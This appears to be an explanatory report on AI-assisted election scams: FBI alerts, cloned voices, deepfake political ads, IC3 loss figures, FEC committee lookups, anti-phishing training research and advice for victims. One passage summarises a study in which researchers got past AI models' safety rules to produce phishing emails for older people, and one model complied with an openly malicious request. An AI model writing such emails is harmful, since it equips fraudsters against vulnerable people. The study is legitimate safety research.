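The FBI had covered the subject at more length in December 2024, a month after the presidential election, in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (alert number I-120324-PSA). Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from the examples it has learned from. The alert lists 17 criminal uses, none of which concerns an election.

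Several of the 17 criminal uses of AI in the FBI's 2024 alert come close to these election schemes. The FBI wrote that criminals make images of celebrities promoting goods that never arrive, which would suit the merchandise scheme. They also make pictures of disasters and wars to collect money for fake charities, much as a scam PAC collects for a fake cause, and promotional videos for investment fraud, which a campaign investment pool could use. The FBI therefore had good reason to expect AI in election scams, but that expectation is weaker evidence than an actual case, and the alert gives no figures for any of the uses.

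On 16 October 2026, a day after the election scam alert, the FBI and CISA published a joint alert on phishing. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reports their warning that criminals could use AI to write emails and texts that seem to come from election authorities, campaigns or other trusted organisations. The agencies addressed candidates, campaign organisations and election administrators as well as the public, and were as concerned about stolen passwords as about personal data. Stolen passwords could also put donors at risk, because a criminal who got into a campaign worker's account could write to the campaign's real supporters from its real address, and those messages would be harder to spot than imitations.

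The joint alert refers to AI as "super intelligence", although the FBI had written "artificial intelligence" the day before. Both terms refer to the same technology. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Skinner was reporting on a further FBI announcement, made on 5 December, that hackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. The FBI's election scam alert had warned of what scammers "could" do, whereas this announcement described attacks that had happened. The attacks targeted the computer systems of governments, police forces and companies. They show that criminals were using AI in the weeks around the election, but not whether any of them used it on donors or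 voters.

### Written messages

AI saves a scammer much more on writing than on sending, mostly in personalised messages and conversations, which the scammer would otherwise have to handle one at a time. If a scammer sends the same text to 100,000 people at a cent each, sending it costs $1,000, but the text is written only once, so saving an hour of writing makes little difference. Writing a personal message to each of 10,000 people, at five minutes a message, would take more than 800 hours by hand and very little time with AI.

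Foreign criminals also use AI for translation, to limit the spelling and grammar mistakes that might put off American victims, the FBI wrote in a December 2024 alert. This matters less in election scams than in many others, because a scammer who joins a campaign's mailing list can copy a genuine appeal word for word. Registration warnings are also easy to imitate. The text that circulated in Baltimore County in 2024 was only a few lines long, and a genuine reminder would have served as a model.

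No honest campaign offers an investment pool, so the organiser of a fake one has no original to copy. A supporter thinking of investing may have questions and may want several days of reassurance before paying. A chatbot could reply at any hour and deal with hundreds of supporters at once. The FBI's December 2024 alert listed chatbots, but only as a way to get visitors to fraudulent websites to click on malicious links.

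A scammer might use AI to write messages even if it persuades only a few more people to give. As a hypothetical example, suppose sending 100,000 texts costs $1,000. If one recipient in 1,000 gives $25, the texts bring in $2,500, for a profit of $1,500. If better wording persuades two in 1,000, the profit rises to $4,000.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports an experiment with 108 older volunteers, recruited through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The researchers sent each volunteer one to three phishing emails that AI models had written after the researchers got around the models' safety rules. Anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page explaining the study. Some volunteers clicked, including on an email that Meta's AI model wrote without a refusal or a warning, even though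 the request openly stated a malicious purpose.

The experiment is good evidence that widely available AI models could produce phishing emails that work on older people, but it is harder to apply to election scams. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, which may have changed how carefully they read them. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than giving a card number or a driver's licence number. Measuring what AI added would also require knowing how many similar people would click on a message written by a person.

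AI may have little room to increase the response to registration texts. The Harvard laboratory's short warnings in 2024 already drew about 20 to 50 visits per 100 texts, so more polished wording can't raise the response many times over. Donation appeals probably start from a much lower rate, so AI has more room to raise it.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning needs recordings of the person, and candidates supply hours of them. The obvious use is a phone call asking for money, since campaigns already send recorded calls in which the candidate speaks. A recorded call also suits a scammer because the listener can't ask questions. A cloned voice could also help promote a fake campaign investment pool by making the candidate seem to vouch for the organiser. It would add less to a registration scheme, because few voters know what their state's election officials sound like.

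In the clearest case of AI voices in political impersonation, the attackers wanted passwords and control of accounts, not donations. In May 2025, the FBI warned that since April attackers had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages that seemed to come from senior US officials (Gov1, 2025). Most of the targets were current or former federal and state officials and their contacts. The attackers could then use the compromised accounts to reach more officials.

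Complaints about government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, according to annual FBI figures reported by MeriTalk (2026). The FBI mentioned AI voice messages as one of the methods used. But the totals also include ordinary texts and calls from people using their own voices, so they don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

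It is also uncertain whether donors would recognise a candidate's cloned voice as fake. In a July 2026 alert, the FBI wrote that cloned voices "can sound nearly identical" to real ones. An experiment that asked people to tell real recordings from cloned ones would probably overstate how well donors do, because participants would know that some voices were fake. A donor who answers the phone during dinner has had no such warning, and the line may be poor. Donors also know a candidate's voice mostly from broadcasts, and they cannot verify the caller by asking something only the candidate would know, as they might with a relative.

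The danger of imitated voices is better documented for relatives than for candidates. Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a family member in an emergency, accounted for more than $5 million in AI-related losses reported to IC3 in 2025, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. These calls work partly by causing panic, and a parent may send thousands of dollars within the hour. A candidate's request for $25 before a deadline creates some urgency, but much less.

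### Images and video

In the merchandise scheme, scammers can use AI to generate photographs of hats and flags that don't exist. They could instead copy pictures from a real shop, but buyers might then find the originals and notice that the real seller has a different name.

AI-generated video is most useful to scammers running fake campaign investment pools. Scammers seeking donations can reuse genuine footage of a candidate asking for them, but genuine footage of a candidate guaranteeing donors a profit is unlikely to exist, so investment scammers have to fabricate it. The closest known example is the sale of worthless "Trump cards". Some advertisements for them used deepfakes by early 2024, but buyers of "Trump Bucks" had begun losing money well before then.

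A realistic AI video of a politician is not fraud in itself. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes an advertisement by the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivers partly altered remarks. The advertisement was meant to win votes and did not trick viewers into paying.

### Copied and generated websites

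AI can write a website's text and code, which mainly helps someone who needs many different sites. Prosecutors say Jason Pallante created dozens for the 2023–24 primaries, and adapting the text to each candidate is the kind of work AI makes quicker. AI is less useful for a fake voter registration page, because the scammer wants it to look exactly like the state's own, and copying the real page does that better than generating a new one.

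The FBI's July 2026 alert describes a fraud that combined the two techniques. Scammers posted AI-generated videos on a social media platform in which a senior FBI leader appeared to encourage people to report crimes to IC3. The videos sent viewers to a copy of IC3's website where only the complaint form worked and every other link led back to the home page. The form asked for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. Victims then received a reference number and a promise that someone would contact them.

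This is the nearest parallel to the registration scheme, because a trusted official seems to send people to a copied government page that collects their data. The alert is also stronger evidence than the general statement in October, because the FBI based it on complaints. A scammer could replace the FBI leader with a secretary of state and the complaint form with a registration form. But AI was only part of this scheme. It produced the video that brought people in, while a fairly crude copy of the site, with most of its links broken, was enough to collect their details.

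Other election phishing in 2026 did not obviously need AI. In April the Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP), which helps military and overseas voters, warned election officials about fraudulent emails in its name. FVAP (2026) described them as a newsletter with links that could steal information or install unauthorised software. The email sent to Rhode Island voters in July relied on a forged sender's address, a technique that long predates generative AI. The Check Point figures that PBS News reported count domain names and do not show how the sites were built.

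AI also doesn't change some of the best warning signs. It can't give a scammer a .gov domain or reopen registration in a state where the deadline has passed. A promise of a guaranteed return on a donation is false even when it comes in a realistic video of the candidate. The FBI wrote that realism makes these schemes harder to detect, which seems most true of people who judge a message by how professional it looks or sounds.

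### Deepfake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The largest documented use of deepfakes of politicians to scam Americans was reported in October 2025, a year before the FBI's alert. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* identified 63 scam advertisers on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Together they had run more than 150,000 political ads at a cost of $49 million.

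The researchers used Meta's public library of political advertisements to identify the biggest spenders over four periods of between one and 90 days, all ending on 1 July 2025. They checked each advertiser against five signs of a scam, including offering benefits that fact-checkers had identified as fake, attracting several complaints from people who said they were victims, and having had advertisements removed by Meta for deceptive practices. They counted an advertiser as a scammer if it showed at least two of the five signs. This method misses small operations and any scam that Meta did not class as political.

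One advertiser, Relief Eligibility Center, altered a real speech Trump gave in the White House Rose Garden so that he appeared to promise $5,000 to every American. It spent $2,500 to $3,000 on the ad, which targeted people over 65 in more than 20 states and had an estimated audience of over a million. The researchers found no sign that it had disclosed the alterations, as Meta's rules require. Other advertisers used deepfakes of Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to promote nonexistent relief payments.

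The $49 million covers everything the 63 advertisers had ever spent on political advertisements, only some of which contained deepfakes. Several of the biggest spenders in the study seem to have done well without deepfakes. From 3 April to 1 July 2025, Relief Eligibility Center spent $141,368, while Hannah Grace spent more than $600,000, Senior Health Daily USA $705,366 and Health Benefits for Seniors $902,890. The advertisements that the study describes for the last three combined images of Trump with a voice promising benefits, and did not make Trump appear to speak. These three advertisers may have run deepfakes too, and the narrators' voices could have been synthetic, but scammers probably would not have spent so much on simpler advertisements that brought in no money.

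The study has limited relevance to the FBI's four schemes. Nearly all the examples offered people money or benefits from the government, while a scam PAC asks for donations. The Tech Transparency Project also found some questionable investment products and merchandise, but none of its examples involved voter registration. The closest link is to data theft, because Hannah Grace's advertisement led to a form asking for a name and email address. Senior Health Daily USA's advertisement led to an online chat, which a simple script could have run, where "Emily" told the researchers they qualified whatever they answered and gave them a phone number to call.

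The study is more useful as evidence of how scammers reach victims. Meta requires political advertisers to submit an official identity document and a US mailing address, and all 63 advertisers had either met these requirements or evaded them. All had also had advertisements removed within the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising on 30 September 2025. Six accounts had each spent more than $1 million before Meta disabled or deleted them. A scam PAC with a deepfake candidate could have reached the same older users, who also saw most of the largest spam PACs' fundraising advertisements.

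Meta declined to comment on the findings to the Tech Transparency Project. It told *The New York Times* that it enforced its rules vigorously and would "invest in building new technical defenses", and that scammers constantly change their tactics to avoid detection. However, the project recognised some of the advertisers because details in their disclaimers matched a scam network it had publicly described in October 2024.

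### What IC3's AI figures measure

IC3 first counted AI-related complaints separately in its annual report for 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The table compares AI-related losses, which PPC Land took from the report, with total losses for each type of crime. Most of the totals also appear in IC3's brochure.

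| Crime type | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Employment | Almost $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | $18.8 million | $1.3 billion | 1.4% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3 billion | 1.0% |
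| Tech and customer support | $19.5 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| All types | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Investment fraud, the type closest to a campaign investment pool, accounts for 71% of the AI losses. PPC Land gives no AI figures for the types closest to the other three schemes, such as charity fraud, non-delivery and phishing. The six types in the table leave only about $161 million for all other types combined, and election scams can account for only part of that amount or of the investment losses. IC3 has no label for elections, so the published data can't narrow the figure further.

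Analysts apply the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, so it probably misses many cases in which the victim never realised that a voice was synthetic. It may also catch some in which AI was merely the bait, such as a fake AI trading program. The FBI argued in the report that the gap between AI losses and all investment losses shows that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may well be true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters hadn't used AI.

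The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of complaints overall. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints, a difference of roughly 10%. The figures therefore don't show that AI makes each fraud more costly.

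Older people, the main donors to spam PACs, reported losing $352 million in AI-related complaints, or 39% of the total for all ages. They filed only 14% of those complaints, compared with 20% of complaints of every kind. They may have encountered AI less often than younger victims, or recognised it less often. The second would be more worrying, since a donor who can't tell that a video is fake is unlikely to report it.

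### What scam PACs managed without AI

The committees run by Kyle Prall and by Matthew Tunstall and his partners together raised more than $4 million, years before generative AI became widely available. AI would have made their advertisements and robocalls cheaper to write and record, but it would not have reduced the price of airtime or advertising space.

AI could also have done little to improve the way these committees deceived donors. They lied about how they would spend the money, so a donor could have confirmed that the caller was human and represented the committee, and still have lost the donation. Realistic voices and images help more when a scammer has to pass for someone else. The allegations against Pallante involve that kind of imitation, but a web designer in 2016 could have produced everything the Justice Department described on the websites.

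Court records may eventually show whether scammers in the 2026 campaign worked differently. By the time prosecutors bring a case, they usually have messages and records of payments to suppliers, which could show who used AI and for what. But based on earlier cases, the court records could take several years to appear.

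## The FBI's protective steps and how far each one helps

The October alert ends with six brief tips. The FBI did not match them to the four schemes, so the pairings in this table are inferences.

| The FBI's tip | What it can stop | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Be wary of unsolicited contact and unknown links | Fake donation appeals and registration pages | Reworded |
| Remember that a donation is not an investment | Campaign investment pools | Reworded |
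| Check a committee's registration and filings with the FEC | Unregistered committees and some registered scam PACs | Adds filings, candidate committees and the cost warning |
| Confirm that contact details belong to the organisation | Impostors | New |
| Research sellers before buying | Merchandise that never ships | Reworded |
| Check voter registration at vote.gov | Fake registration pages | Reworded |

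The FBI's advice to suspect PACs with high overheads closely follows older state guidance. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Wise Giving Tips with Scam PACs* lists the same kinds of expenses in almost the same words, and the Maryland Secretary of State distributes a nearly identical text. Both states add that a scam PAC spends little or nothing on what it promised donors. The FBI left out this second sign, which is more useful because many committees that do real political work also have high overheads.

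### Unsolicited messages and contact details

A donor who ignores the link in a text and types the campaign's web address instead avoids the scammer's page. This works however realistic the message is, which matters now that spelling mistakes are no longer a reliable sign of a scam.

The tip is hard to follow strictly during a campaign, because genuine campaigns also text people who never asked to hear from them. It also doesn't cover scams that people find without receiving a message, for example when someone searching for a candidate's hats finds a fake shop. The FBI also told people not to give personal data to "persons you do not know", but an investment pool spreads by recruitment, so the invitation may come from a friend.

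The Colorado Secretary of State suggests choosing a cause and researching it before donating, rather than waiting for a call or letter. This avoids most impostors and saves honest committees the cost of soliciting the donation. For donors who do take a call, the office recommends asking for the organisation's exact name, its web and postal addresses, the names of the people in charge and the share of the donation that goes to the cause. A scammer can lie, but the donor can write the answers down and check them against public records.

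The new tip on contact details is much more useful if donors hang up and dial the number on the campaign's website than if they only compare it with the number on the phone's screen. Callers can forge the number that appears, so a scammer's number could match the campaign's. The same applies to email, where sender addresses can also be forged, as the state address in the Rhode Island messages was.

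Calling back exposes an impostor but not a registered scam PAC, because the PAC's own staff will answer. Colorado's guidance reasonably treats a dead phone line as a warning sign, but a working line is very little evidence that a PAC is legitimate.

### Promised profits and campaign merchandise

People can follow the investment tip without doing any research. A campaign has no profit to share, so anyone who remembers the tip can turn down every campaign investment pool. The tip helps less when the seller avoids the word "donation", as the sellers of Trump Bucks did when they offered cards and certificates that buyers could supposedly cash in later.

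People may also forget the tip. In a USC Schaeffer Center trial of investment fraud education, people who had only watched a video or read a text were no better than an untrained group at spotting fraudulent offers six months later. The benefit lasted among those who received a reminder after three months. Supporters who read the FBI's 2024 alert may therefore have needed a reminder in 2026.

For merchandise, the FBI recommends looking for reviews and for complaints on BBB.org, the website of the Better Business Bureau, a private non-profit network. The BBB.org link in the online alert appears to lead to an address on IC3's own site, probably because of a coding error, so readers may have to type "BBB.org" themselves.

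Complaints can expose a seller who has cheated people for months, but they help much less with a shop that opened three weeks before the election, because its first customers are still waiting for their parcels. A clean record may mean only that the shop is new. Scammers can also write their own reviews. Buyers who want official merchandise can avoid most of the problem by following the store link on the candidate's website.

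### Voter registration through vote.gov

Vote.gov is a federal website that directs people to their state's election pages. A voter types vote.gov into a browser, chooses a state and follows the link to look up their record, usually by entering a name and date of birth. They can then check whether a warning about their registration is true without clicking the link in the message.

Typing a website's full address is safer than searching for the site, because a search might turn up one of the many new domains containing "vote" that PBS News reported on.

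The lookup can't recover data that someone has already entered on a fake page. It may also reveal a genuine problem only after the state's deadline to fix it has passed. To check texts about polling places, voters need other sites instead of the lookup. In its election crimes alert, the FBI directed them to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission and USA.gov for the location and hours.

### How to look up a committee at the FEC

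The FBI linked to the FEC's list of committees but did not explain how to use it. A lookup takes a few minutes:

1. Find the committee. Search for the name in the "paid for by" notice on the donation page. The slogan at the top of the message may not be a committee's name at all.
2. Confirm the exact name and identifier. Each federal committee has an ID consisting of the letter C and eight digits. Several committees can have similar names, so compare the address, treasurer and website on the registration form with those on the donation page.
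3. Open the latest report. Check which dates it covers, since a report filed in October may stop at the end of September.
4. Read the totals for the year so far. The main ones are receipts, operating expenditures, contributions to candidates and other committees, and independent expenditures.

Suppose a PAC reports $1 million in receipts, $850,000 in operating expenditures, $10,000 in contributions to candidates and $40,000 in independent expenditures, with $100,000 left in the bank. It spent 85% of its receipts on operating costs and 5% on the two most clearly political items. That is a good reason to look further, but operating expenditures can include canvassers' wages as well as fundraising. The donor has to check the itemised payments to see who received the money and what the committee said it was for. Those descriptions can be disputed too, as the dispute over the Progressive Turnout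 Project's advertisements showed.

The Colorado Secretary of State also recommends checking whether the committee shares an address with one of its suppliers, which may mean that the committee's managers are paying themselves. A small committee might have an innocent reason, such as using its accountant's office as a mailing address.

The totals mean different things for different committees. A super PAC can't give to candidates, so it normally reports zero contributions to them. A candidate's own committee records most of its campaigning, including staff and advertising, as operating expenditures, so a high figure there is not a warning sign. The FBI limited its warning about operating costs to PACs and super PACs, but readers could easily miss this because the same tip also mentions candidate committees.

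A PAC has ten days to register after it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year, so an honest new one may briefly be missing from the list of registered committees. Its first financial report may come much later. The last regular report due before the midterms covered activity only up to 14 October, the day before the FBI's alert, so a PAC that began raising money on 15 October had no regular report due until 3 December, a month after the election. It would have had to report large independent expenditures within a day or two, but not its fundraising costs.

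Some political organisations never appear in the FEC's list. Colorado's guidance directs donors to state election agencies for state PACs and to the Internal Revenue Service for "527s", political organisations that file there instead of with the FEC.

Looking up a committee's record shows that it exists and how it says it spends money, but not whether the message that named it is genuine. An impostor has good reason to name a real committee with years of respectable filings and link to a payment page the impostor controls. After checking the record, a donor still needs to find the committee's donation page without using any link in the message.

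### Christopher Richardson's false reports

A PAC's official filings can themselves be false. In March 2020 Christopher Richardson created a super PAC called Americans for Progressive Action USA, with invented names for its treasurer and designated agent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Maintaining Fictitious Super PAC and Credit Card Fraud* (2024). He filed a quarterly report claiming $4.8 million from several invented donors. Several weeks later he falsely reported spending more than $1.5 million on advertisements and media production opposing certain Senate candidates.

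A donor who checked those reports against the FBI's cost warning would have found little to worry about. The committee seemed to have spent about 31% of its receipts on political advertising within weeks of its creation, which is very different from how a typical scam PAC's accounts look.

Another report contained a better clue. In it, Richardson claimed to have refunded the $4.8 million, but if the committee had spent $1.5 million of that money, it would have had only $3.3 million left to return. A careful reader could have noticed the contradiction, but only after the later report appeared.

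The case shows how false a filing can be, but not how a scam PAC profits, because the Justice Department did not say that Richardson took money from real donors. He used the name of one fictitious donor to get a credit card and made about 200 transactions with it. In February 2024 he pleaded guilty to making a false entry in a record and to access device fraud, the latter for the credit card. The charges carried maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Pleads Guilty to Maintaining Fictitious Super PAC and Credit Card Fraud*. He was sentenced to 18 months.

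Prosecutors could have pursued a similar case during the 2026 campaign even though the FEC had lost its quorum and could not impose penalties. Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service explained that the loss of a quorum does not affect the Justice Department's criminal enforcement.

### Whether advice changes behaviour

No study appears to have tested the FBI's six tips on election scams. *What does trust have to do with it?* (DeLiema, Robb and Wendel, 2024) came closest, with an online experiment on scams that impersonate government agencies and companies. American adults were randomly assigned to different groups. Some read 435 words of tips on spotting fake websites and emails, and others read the tips and then practised on eight mock messages with immediate feedback. Two control groups read unrelated or general material.

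Both kinds of training helped people recognise scams and genuine messages straight afterwards. In a separate sample tested a median of 19 days after the training, the benefit for detecting scams was smaller. The FBI published its alert 19 days before the midterms, so people who read it that day may have lost some of the benefit by the election. Unlike a voter glancing at a text message, the participants also knew they were looking for fakes.

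Workplace trials avoid that problem by sending employees simulated phishing emails without warning, and their results are mostly discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw a training page or, in the control group, an error message. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

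The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on the least effective email, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. The click rate for the vacation email was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because many people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

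*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found, in a trial of 12,511 employees at a financial technology company, that training had no significant effect on whether people clicked on phishing emails or reported them. The training explained less than 1% of the variation in either. The untrained group had only 462 people because the company needed most staff to complete their annual course, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Click rates rose from 7% for easy-to-spot emails to 15% for hard ones.

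Training might even do some harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses of 19,341 university employees to 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. It estimated that clicking on one email and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. People may have learned that a click had no consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the page urged people to report suspicious messages or explained the emotions and mental shortcuts that scammers exploit. The study was not randomised, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between employees.

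Other research is more encouraging. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of monthly simulated phishing emails and mandatory training. Employees' susceptibility fell by about half within six months. But the researchers compared employees only with their own results before training, not with an untrained group, so easier emails later in the year could explain some of the drop.

In a 2024 review of 69 studies, researchers at Leiden University found that training clearly improved knowledge and attitudes but changed behaviour only minimally, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This helps explain the mixed results, since people can know the right answer in a quiz and still click a scam link when they are busy.

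The best evidence that warnings can stop people from sending money comes from a randomised trial of 2,253 mail fraud victims, which Langton, DeLiema and colleagues ran with the US Postal Inspection Service (*Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, 2026). Inspectors had intercepted envelopes that the victims had sent to scammers, and the researchers used the return addresses to contact the victims. Such victims normally get their envelopes back with a return-to-sender sticker and no explanation (Langton and DeLiema, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, 2025).

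Over the next four months, the researchers checked intercepted mail for new payments. Repeated mailings reduced the rate of repeat victimisation by five percentage points compared with no warning. An earlier summary of the trial, *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), put the reduction at 22.4% for a letter followed by five more mailings and 8.6% for the letter alone. These figures imply that about 22% of unwarned victims paid again, compared with about 17% of those who received the repeated mailings.

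The trial measured payments, which are stronger evidence than clicks. But everyone in it had already lost money to a mail scam, and Langton and DeLiema wrote that researchers still need to test the approach on scams by text, phone and website. The FBI's alert resembles the single letter more than the series of mailings, and it reached only people who looked for it or saw it in the news. Regular reminders from campaigns, banks or election offices might help more, though nobody seems to have tested them against election scams.

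### After paying or giving away data

The FBI's alert focused on reporting and included no advice about banks, credit freezes or keeping evidence. Those steps come from consumer protection law and standard guidance from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

Anyone who has paid a scammer should call the bank or card issuer first, using the number on the card or a statement. A bank may be able to stop a cheque or recall a transfer if the customer acts quickly. Federal law lets credit card holders dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, normally within 60 days of the first statement showing it. A donation is harder to dispute because the donor approved the payment and expected nothing in return, but an issuer may still reverse it if the recipient lied about who they were. Cash, gift cards and cryptocurrency are much harder to recover. The Colorado Secretary of State advises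 donors never to give by gift card or wire transfer and says anyone who asks them to is a scammer.

Donors should also look for repeat charges. Some PACs use a pre-checked box to turn a single gift into a monthly one, according to the Colorado guidance. The donor may then need to cancel the recurring payment as well as dispute the first charge.

Someone who has given away a Social Security number should freeze their credit. A freeze stops most lenders from seeing a person's credit file, which makes it hard for a thief to open an account in that person's name. It is free, but the victim must request it separately from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three main credit bureaus. A freeze does not protect existing bank accounts or prevent someone from changing a voter registration, so a victim who entered details on a fake registration page should also check their voter record again through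 vote.gov. The Federal Trade Commission's IdentityTheft.gov provides a recovery plan based on what the thief obtained.

Before deleting the message or blocking the sender, victims should save the full email or text, the sender's address or number, the page's web address, screenshots, receipts and the relevant bank statement. A fake donation page can disappear within days, so a screenshot may be the only record of what the donor saw. The FBI asked for screenshots in its election crimes alert, but only of threats and false posts about voting.

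The FBI asks victims to report election scams to IC3 or a local field office and to include:

- the name of the person or company that contacted them
- phone numbers, postal and email addresses, and websites
- details of any payment, including the method
- an account of how the contact began, what the scammer said and what the victim provided

Victims should type ic3.gov into the browser themselves, because scammers have copied that site too. In 2024 the FBI asked people to report "as quickly as possible", but it dropped those words in 2026. Reporting quickly still matters because IC3 can sometimes help a bank freeze stolen money before the thief moves it.

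For suspected scam PACs, the Colorado guidance also lists the election crimes coordinator at the FBI field office, the FEC's inspector general and the state attorney general as contacts. The attorney general may be especially useful if the caller pretended to represent a charity, which is illegal in most states.

The 2026 alert leaves out the Justice Department's Elder Justice Hotline. In 2024 the FBI told people aged 60 or over that they could call the hotline, on 833-372-8311, for help filing an IC3 complaint. The FBI did not explain the omission, which alone doesn't show that the service has closed.
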